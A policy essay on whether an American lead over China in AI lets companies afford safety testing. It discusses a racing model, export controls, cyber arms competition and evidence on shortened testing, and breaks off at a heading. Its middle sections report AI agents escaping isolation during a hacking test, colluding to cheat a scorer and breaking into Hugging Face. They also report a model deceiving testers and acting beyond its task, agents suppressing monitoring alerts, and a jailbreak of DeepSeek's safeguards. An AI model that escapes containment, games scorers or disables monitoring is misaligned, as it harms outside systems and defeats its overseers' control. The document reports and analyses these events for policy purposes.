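The percentage depends heavily on what a model costs to train. Kaplan says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. On H100 chips running at 40% efficiency, at an assumed $2 an hour per chip, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, so $25 million of tests would add 18%. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a company that took the $25 million out of its computing budget would fall behind by about a month. This calculation is pessimistic because it ignores what companies spend on experiments and assumes that they cannot raise another $25 million.

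Waiting for a government review could use up more of the US lead than testing would. The 90-day review in an early draft of Trump's executive order would take up almost half of a seven-month lead if all other work stopped. But a company can train its next model while officials examine the last one. The company would lose sales during the review but not necessarily its technical lead, and selected defenders could already be using the model to look for flaws.

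Alexander's estimate covers testing for dangers but not fixing them. If a test shows that a model ignores instructions or that anyone can get around its filters, the company may need months to fix the problem. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a far more capable AI reliable. Rendall and colleagues write that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best people at most cognitive tasks, is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. So a racing company saves little time by skipping routine tests, but it could save a lot by releasing a model without fixing the problems that tests reveal.

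Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and location tags on chips could help enforce both a treaty and export controls. Alexander points out that the rules under discussion would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power only to about 9.8 times. Selling China advanced chips would reduce it to about two times, according to a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Someone who wants the largest possible lead should therefore worry much more about chip sales than about safety rules.

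### A model of two rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how a close rival affects caution. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

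A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks the rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. The follower then has two options:

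- If it overtakes, it succeeds with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so it can expect *s* − Δ.
- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).

Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore cannot be safer than Δ/*e* without tempting the follower to overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses

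*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

For example, suppose that enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. That would give it almost a 30% chance of success, whereas it gets nothing if the leader wins. To remove that incentive, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving enmity to 0.5 would reduce that chance to 60%.

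The model uses the same level of enmity, *e*, for every team, but only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation. If the United States leads, its safety depends on how bad China thinks an American victory would be. The United States could therefore make itself safer by getting further ahead or by making its victory less frightening to China. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

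#### The model in months

A lead of 1 in this model is the amount of ground a team loses by going from no precautions to total safety. If total safety delays a team by *M* months, a lead of *L* months is therefore *L*/*M*. The table uses this conversion, which is not in the paper, to show the chance of disaster when enmity is 1:

| Delay from total safety | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 18 months |
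|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 67% | 42% | 0% |
| 24 months | 83% | 71% | 25% |
| 36 months | 89% | 81% | 50% |

These percentages illustrate when a lead matters and are not forecasts. If full caution adds only days of delay, as Alexander estimates for testing, even a short lead leaves enough time for it. If it adds a year, McGuire's 18-month lead would remove the pressure that a seven-month lead would leave in place. If it adds three years, neither lead is long enough.

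#### Knowing who is ahead

Knowing how close the race is can also make teams in the model more dangerous. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster averages 67%, because small leads are common and a team with a small lead takes few precautions.

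Information makes the leader safer only if the lead turns out to be more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. By this logic, publishing AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap could add to the pressure on American companies, while an estimate of 18 months could relieve it. But governments also need such estimates to judge how much time defenders have.

### What the model leaves out

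Most importantly for McGuire's argument, the model assigns capabilities at random, so no team has to work for its lead. A real country might have to race for years to get far enough ahead to be careful, and it could have a disaster on the way.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a country that doesn't race faces a 3% chance of a serious accident with each new model. Racing raises that chance to 5% for four models but gains the country a lead that lets it cut the chance to 1% afterwards. After the first four models, the chance of at least one accident is 19% with racing and 11% without. Racing lowers the overall chance of an accident only if the country keeps its lead and stays cautious for at least five more models.

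Export controls avoid part of this problem, because they can lengthen the lead without making American companies take more risks. They fit the model's assumption that the leader simply has an advantage more closely.

The race in the model also ends when one team wins, and the other teams no longer matter. In AI, companies release new systems every few months, and a company that falls behind can later take the lead. This could make caution easier, because losing one round isn't final, but it could also mean that the competitive pressure never ends.

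In the model, disasters happen only when the winner's precautions fail. But in cyber security, a company in third place can do great harm by publishing an AI model that helps criminals break into hospitals.

#### Rivals in the same country

An American company's closest rival is usually another American company. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, adding more teams always increases the danger because it makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader.

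Suppose that full caution takes 12 months and that China is seven months behind with an enmity of 1. If China were the only rival, the leader could choose a safety level of up to 0.58. A second American company one month behind would lower that limit to 0.42, even with an enmity of only 0.2. Extending the lead over China to 18 months would not raise the limit, because the American rival sets it.

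Washington can make both American companies run the same tests, so that neither falls behind the other by being careful, but it cannot make Moonshot, a Chinese company, run them. A lead over China would then matter mainly because it lets the government impose such rules without American companies falling behind Chinese ones.

### Whether a large lead buys safety

Anthropic argues in its May 2026 paper that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models before taking prudent precautions. Governments might also hesitate to require caution for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would relieve this pressure and improve the prospects for safety talks with Beijing. McGuire argues similarly that a larger lead would give Washington time to regulate AI well.

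Anthropic adds that a close race with Chinese companies would be especially dangerous because those companies take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker, but not that racing was the reason. A company might also neglect safeguards because its customers don't ask for them or because it has few people to build them.

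The two-team model supports Anthropic's claim that a larger lead makes it easier to be cautious. But the leading team in the model prefers caution whenever its lead allows, and a real government may not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that his argument assumes Washington would want to do so. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would do what its makers intend. They also warn that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

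Arbel and Tokson give examples of American officials using the race to argue against caution while the US was ahead. After returning to office, Trump rescinded Biden's order that made AI companies report basic safety information, and the White House later called its AI plan "Winning the Race". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend). Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

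These examples show that a lead of several months has not made these officials feel safe. They might feel safer with a lead of two years, but someone who believes the winner takes everything could find reasons to hurry whatever the size of the lead.

#### The case against deregulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must drop safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks dropping the rules makes sense only if a lead lasts, the rules slow companies down substantially, and moving faster without them improves national security.

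As evidence against a lasting US lead, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. But such gaps also shrink when a test becomes too easy for both countries' models, and AISI found that China had stayed roughly four to seven months behind in hacking ability. The national lead can last if American companies keep improving, even though any one model's advantage is short-lived.

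Abiri also argues that good rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. The comparison with cars is weak evidence about AI. Alexander's estimate supports Abiri better, at least for testing rules. Alexander worries more about rules that burden everyone who uses AI, such as a Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check their AI systems for discrimination every year. Such rules could slow a hospital's use of AI without affecting the American lead in models.

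Whether moving faster improves security depends on which rules a country drops. Dropping a slow approval process could get a defensive tool to a power company sooner. But dropping requirements to protect models from theft would help Chinese spies, and dropping tests of a model's filters would help criminals. Abiri makes a strong argument against removing safety rules wholesale, but McGuire can accept most of it because he proposes limiting China rather than loosening rules for American companies.

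#### Pressure and excuses

Arbel and Tokson think racing weakens safety in two ways. It puts real pressure on companies, and it gives companies that already neglect safety "a convenient alibi". Lobbyists have used this excuse for years. Before Trump returned to office, Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* described an advertising campaign, partly funded by Meta, that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". A longer lead could relieve the real pressure, but companies trying to avoid rules could still exaggerate it.

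Arbel and Tokson also fear that people in a race will hand too many decisions to AI because it works faster than they do. A cyber defender, for example, might let an AI agent shut down parts of a hospital's network without asking anyone. The agent might stop an intruder in seconds, but a false alarm might lead it to cut off patient records.

Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having, and Anthropic agrees that the contest has no end point. They disagree about how urgent the lead is. Anthropic thinks democracies have a short time to secure a commanding lead. Arbel and Tokson think a lead brings modest, temporary benefits that governments should weigh against its drawbacks, as they do with medicines or power plants.

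#### Three dangers at once

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival could overtake you, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI. Measures against one danger can make another worse. A larger lead makes China less likely to overtake America and could leave more time to keep the AI under control. But if Beijing thought America was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might attack first.

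Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen soon. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The danger would grow if one country's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly, or if a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, was already under way.

This argument is mostly about AI systems that do not yet exist. A lead in the hacking ability of today's AI is unlikely to start a war by itself, but it could frighten China. In the two-team model, doubling the lead does not make the race safer if it also doubles the follower's enmity.

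### When defence looks like an attack

In a security dilemma, a country takes steps to defend itself, its rival sees them as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an AI race can create such a dilemma where none existed, because each country treats the other's investment as proof that the race is real.

The search for software flaws is especially likely to have this effect because outsiders cannot tell whether a model is looking for flaws on behalf of a defender or a spy, and they cannot count flaws as they might count missiles.

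Project Glasswing could look threatening to the Chinese government. Under the project, Anthropic gave a powerful hacking model to American companies, barred Chinese ones and kept thousands of suspected software flaws secret. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign governments, also used an Anthropic model. Keeping the flaws secret protects users until a patch exists, but a country preparing to attack China would also keep them secret.

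Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords when the other side "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Stan (2026) writes in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that China champions open AI in public but privately fears Mythos, a closed model.

#### Zhou's answer to Mythos

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said in June 2026 that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others", according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He called China's exclusion from Mythos "one-way transparency".

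Zhou saw this as the second such threat. The first came from foreign hacking groups that hid in Chinese networks for long periods, and 360 spent 20 years dealing with it, according to a company press release in Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026). American officials could describe Volt Typhoon in almost the same way.

In the same speech, Zhou presented two tools, one that finds flaws and one that automates network defence. 360 also started an alliance, openly modelled on Glasswing, to give Chinese technology companies and critical infrastructure operators early access. Zhou wants China to find and patch its own flaws before anyone else finds them, and McGuire wants the same for the United States.

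But Zhou also wants the new tools for offensive advantage and as a deterrent, which Zhou compares to nuclear weapons. One weakness of the comparison is that a country can show its rival that it has nuclear weapons without making them useless, but if it reveals a software flaw, the rival can patch it. Each side therefore has to guess what the other has, and may assume the worst.

American observers reacted to 360's announcement much as Zhou had reacted to Mythos. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* treats 360's flaw-finding tool as a sign that the AI race is becoming a cyber arms race in which offence matters more than defence. So each country's new tool has become a reason for the other to build more, even though the makers of both tools present them at least partly as defences.

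360 says its tool has found 3,432 vulnerabilities, 105 of which Chinese authorities have confirmed. Reuters could not verify this, and 360 has a product to sell. But exaggerated claims can contribute to a security dilemma as much as true ones if American officials believe them.

#### An older pattern, and a way to soften it

An earlier case suggests that American work on hacking tools can prompt Chinese work. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest for systems that find, exploit and patch flaws automatically. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* reports that the contest spurred China's interest and that China had held at least seven of its own since 2017. A Chinese military university won the first, and two years later the military began running contests itself. China might have wanted such tools even without the American contest.

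Shared patches can make a lead look less threatening. In September 2026 the California firm Calif, which had also reported the PHP flaw, showed how it could simulate a major breach of WeChat, the app that much of daily life in China depends on. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that WeChat's owner, Tencent, has since dealt with the risk. The episode probably worried Chinese officials, but it also left WeChat's users safer.

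If American companies regularly reported such flaws to Chinese developers, Beijing would have less reason to fear an American lead. The United States would give up some chances to spy, and some officials would object. Beijing already gets some of this reassurance from patches for software that both countries use, but those patches do not show which flaws American agencies have kept for themselves.

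### Whether China is racing

Much of the American case for racing depends on the belief that China is racing too. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the development of nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to beat America to it. They cite research which concludes that almost all the promotion of this idea has come from people and organisations linked to the United States, including technology companies. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is odd for a country in a race.

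Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then it accepts weaker models, tries to keep the gap to one or two years, and hopes to get more out of AI by putting it into factories, robots and weapons sooner. Alexander thinks most Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence, because otherwise they would be more alarmed about being a year or two behind.

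Chinese officials' stated fears fit this account. State security minister Chen Yixin's September essay on AI risks does not mention human extinction, Thorbecke notes. Chen put threats to political security and ideology first, according to Martin, and Thorbecke lists cyber threats second. But officials do not disclose secret programmes in public, so their statements are weak evidence about what the Chinese state is building.

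China could also be racing in hacking without racing to superintelligence. Zhou said Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind in basic ability, but China "cannot afford to wait" for them to catch up before looking for software flaws. 360 therefore combines weaker models with databases of known flaws, automated tools and its experts' knowledge. Starting sooner because a rival is ahead fits the definition of racing, although looking for flaws in one's own software is hardly reckless.

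The evidence from Chinese model developers is mixed. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which made the model worse at hacking. A company that cared only about catching up would not have done that. But Moonshot also published the weights of a model that refused none of AISI's requests. It may have done so to win customers rather than to beat the United States, and competition with DeepSeek or Alibaba could make it rush just as much.

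If China is mostly following, American companies have less to lose by being careful. Chinese developers learn from American models, so when an American company spends two more months on testing, its Chinese rivals may also have to wait longer for something to copy. The company would then lose less than two months of its lead.

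## Whether competition has shortened safety testing

If a close rival makes developers less careful, there should be signs of it in how they test their models, such as shorter tests, weakened internal rules, or the release of models with known faults. Developers can do all of these things for other reasons, so the evidence must also link them to a rival, for example by showing that a manager cut a test short because a competitor was about to launch. The evidence counts against racing China in particular only if that rival is Chinese.

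AI companies rarely publish how long they tested a model or why they stopped. Most of what outsiders know comes from testers, lawsuits, and companies' reports on things that went wrong.

### Days instead of weeks

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, after allowing months for earlier ones, including six for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

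According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers were still complaining in July 2026 that some of them got days with a model before its release, down from weeks.

These two reports don't establish a trend. If OpenAI's testers already had only days in spring 2025, the testers whose time fell from weeks to days by 2026 were probably different people or were working on other companies' models. Both reports also rely on what testers said, and outside testers don't see all of a company's own testing. A company that releases small updates every few weeks might reasonably spend less time testing each one.

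On the other hand, models that can work for longer take longer to test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's hardest network took 15.4 hours, so running twelve in a row would take about eight days. Testers can run attacks in parallel, but only with enough access to the model. Axios reports that outside testers often share a single connection with a usage limit, which they quickly reach.

More testing time would not solve every problem. Some models cheat on tests or detect that they are being tested. Good hacking tests also need software flaws that are not yet public, because a model may have had the public ones in its training data. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that these unknown flaws can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

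Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testing periods are short, access is limited and costs are high because companies let outsiders test their models voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they check. If Chan is right, a law giving testers several weeks with each model would help even if the companies kept competing as hard as they do now.

The article describes American companies racing one another to market and does not mention China. It supports the claim that competition shortens outside testing, but it does not show how much of that effect would remain without Chinese rivals.

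### Safety rules with exceptions for competitors

Written rules are better evidence than testers' memories. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards it requires. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities but without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

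That last condition should stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither may go below the other. It does much less when the other developer has no safeguards, since almost any safeguards would then meet the condition. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download and which refused none of AISI's requests, is arguably the kind of release that the clause describes. A Chinese company could therefore weaken American safeguards directly through this clause.

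OpenAI is not known to have used it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its upcoming Astra model approached the framework's highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI was also adding safeguards at the time, even though Kimi K3 had just come out.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a looser exception, under which the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

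Anthropic's policy used to have a clause much like OpenAI's, but in February 2026 the company dropped the policy's promise to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Kaplan told Time that promises by one company made little sense if its competitors were racing ahead. This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a written safety rule and giving competition as a reason.

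The change doesn't show that Anthropic tested less afterward. Two months later, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, which cost it some sales. Kaplan's reason applies as much to American competitors as to Chinese ones, and Anthropic's closest competitors were OpenAI and Google.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known accident during AI testing happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. The company ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which models try to turn known flaws into working attacks. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

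About 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up work, and searched together for ways to cheat. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit can't be exploited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon found a trick for producing the right answers, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents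 got their answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

There had been several warnings:

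| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the agents but decide that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and hacking tests are running again |
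| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The company accepts that some early signs should have led it to act sooner. It says the people who handled the July investigation did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

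### Whether haste caused the break-in

The agents attacked during a large safety test, so a longer test under the same conditions would have given them more time to attack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued afterwards that release is no longer the important barrier, because a badly behaved model can already do harm during training or internal tests. The number of days between the end of training and release therefore does not measure this kind of carelessness.

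Haste could still have played a part. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, which it used on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company also left out protections that customers' versions of the model have. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the model's attempts to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

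Some of these protections had to be off for the test to show what the model can do at its worst. That doesn't explain why the agents weren't monitored, since monitoring need not have limited what they could do.

Cost might explain it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power. If the same overhead applied to all the computing behind a model, and the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, monitoring would set the company back by

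ln 1.2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.10 years

or about five weeks. That is far more than Alexander's estimate of two or three days for routine safety tests. A company with a rival one month behind would have a reason to economise on it. But a company with no rivals also likes to save money, and OpenAI has not said that it left these tests unmonitored to save either money or time.

The decisions of 27 June and 8 July are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI may have been in a hurry when it kept the test running after an alert and restarted it three days after opening an investigation. It may instead have thought that the problem was a misused piece of software and that rebuilding the software had solved the problem. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or competitor.

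Training also contributed. In some runs, OpenAI's models received rewards after getting around a restriction to complete a task, which can teach them to do it again. More careful developers might have noticed this earlier, but catching every such shortcut is difficult even without time pressure. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. The similar mistakes at all three companies could reflect shared competitive pressure or a technical problem that none of them has solved.

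METR's report cannot settle the matter. Two of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their remit covered what the agents did, but not OpenAI's response or its plans for improvement. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for deeper investigations in which outsiders could interview staff. Evidence of a deadline would most likely turn up in interviews and internal messages.

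#### California's allegations

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

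Bonta repeated the charge in a newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but OpenAI writes in its published account that its own alert led to the discovery and that it then informed Hugging Face.

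OpenAI has admitted that it missed signs, so the public record supports that allegation. The public evidence for the allegation about culture is weaker. The state blames growth and speed in general, and its passage on the cause does not mention China or any other rival. If the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal messages, they could show whether managers were worried about a competitor's launch.

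In a separate suit about harm to children, the Florida Attorney General similarly alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put speed to market and commercial gain before users' safety and disregarded repeated warnings. If this is true, OpenAI released a product despite known faults, but the motive Florida alleges is profit.

### A model that OpenAI held back

Developers have also slowed down for safety. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause on 18 August, and eight days later the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the break-in, and early evidence that Astra might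 reach the highest danger level for hacking.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the new model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without asking, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had also become more persistent, which makes it more useful for long tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

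OpenAI had close American rivals and a Chinese one that had released Kimi K3 in July, but it still cancelled a model that was better at valuable work. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the racing argument, that having close rivals prevents a developer from acting on a bad test result. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

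However, the cancellation was a smaller sacrifice than it might seem. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that OpenAI had been releasing models at "breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna all coming out in September. Customers already had a strong model and waited perhaps a few weeks longer for an improvement, since GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in mid-November.

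The break-in had also given OpenAI more reason to be careful. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents. It announced its decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Another scandal might have hurt it more than releasing a product late. The episode shows that a company can resist competitive pressure when it has recently had an accident and officials are watching. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have done in June, when its staff let a test continue after an alert.

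Slowing down did not end the problems either. According to the California suit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. OpenAI may have had these agents before it slowed down. Still, part of the danger is that researchers don't know how to control such systems, and more time reduces that danger only if they learn how.

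### American rivals, investors and China

Even if competition did shorten some tests, it would be hard to tell which pressure was responsible. A company that delays a model may lose customers to another American company, disappoint investors and let Chinese developers catch up, and the length of a test doesn't show which of these worried managers most.

Whether the pressure to shorten testing comes from American or Chinese rivals matters because the remedies differ. In an invented example, a company loses 100 customers for each week it spends testing, 80 to American rivals and 20 to Chinese ones. If every Chinese company disappeared, the company would still lose at least 80. If the US government instead required all American companies to test for the same time, the company would lose about 20. If the numbers were reversed, a rule for American companies would do little to reduce the pressure,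 and a longer lead over China would relieve most of it.

The Financial Times report of April 2025 came less than three months after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American companies, which fits the idea that Chinese competition caused the hurry. But Anthropic, Google and xAI also released strong models in those months, so competition among American companies could explain it too. In 2026, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 8 July, eight days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so that release cannot have been the reason for restarting them. OpenAI slowed down soon after Kimi K3 came out, largely because of the break-in, and Chinese competition was not strong enough to prevent the slowdown.

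A better test would compare how much companies rush models out in markets with and without Chinese competitors. Chinese companies cannot sell hacking models to the operators of American power grids, while Anthropic and OpenAI both offer such models to selected defenders. If the two companies rushed these models out as much as their ordinary ones, their rivalry with each other would be a likelier cause than competition with China. Outsiders could check this only if the companies published their testing times.

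Altman gave another clue in September 2026, when he told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement could be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, so it may have had practical reasons to slow down as well.

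OpenAI has since proposed shared safety checks that developers would have to pass before building more capable models. It argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. OpenAI would have reason to make this argument if it wanted its rivals to accept the same restrictions.

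Arbel and Tokson, who criticize racing, expect that normal competitive pressure would continue even if Washington stopped talking about a race with China. They think developers would then take more care, if only to avoid being liable for damage. That is plausible, but companies already faced legal liability in July 2026, and it didn't prevent the break-in.

### What officials say about China and what they decide

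Politicians and lobbyists mention China much more often than testers do. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without imposing European-style rules on AI developers. That year Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Arbel and Tokson write that the head of a technology trade group called the ban important in the race against China, and that advertisements for it warned against letting China get the upper hand.

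The argument failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a larger bill, and in September California passed SB 53, with its requirements for the largest developers. Counting speeches about China would therefore greatly overstate its effect on the rules. The decisions themselves give a more mixed picture:

| Decision | Main reason given | Effect on caution |
|---|---|---|
| The Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws (2025) | Supporters of the ban had cited China | States can still require safety measures |
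| Anthropic drops its promise to stop training without adequate safeguards (February 2026) | Competitors in general | A weaker written rule |
| Trump pulls an order with a 90-day review and signs one with up to 30 days (2026) | Competition with China | A shorter review than officials had planned |
| The Commerce Department bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Hacking, and foreign military intelligence | Anthropic has to withdraw both models for over two weeks |
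| The administration asks OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Security | Most customers have to wait |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | OpenAI cancels a release |

Shortening the review is the only one of these decisions in which concern about China clearly reduced the time for checking models. The effect of the change is easy to exaggerate, because the review is voluntary and even the shorter version gave the government more time with new models than it had before.

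Fear of China can also slow releases. It was part of the legal case for the June ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that two weeks after the ban, the administration wanted to approve GPT-5.6's first users customer by customer. Both actions suggest that the government was not concerned only with speed.

Trump's repeal of Biden's reporting rules in January 2025 is harder to classify. The White House wanted to strengthen American leadership in AI, so rivalry with other countries was part of the reason. But the repeal ended companies' duty to tell the government about safety tests and did not limit the testing they could do. Its main effect may have been to make it harder for outsiders to notice if companies shortened their testing.

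## Whether the lead can be spent on caution

Some people accept both arguments. They want the United States to stay ahead of China, and they want American companies to use part of that lead to go slower. The best-known is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who supports export controls and has called for slower AI development since September 2026.

### What spending a lead means

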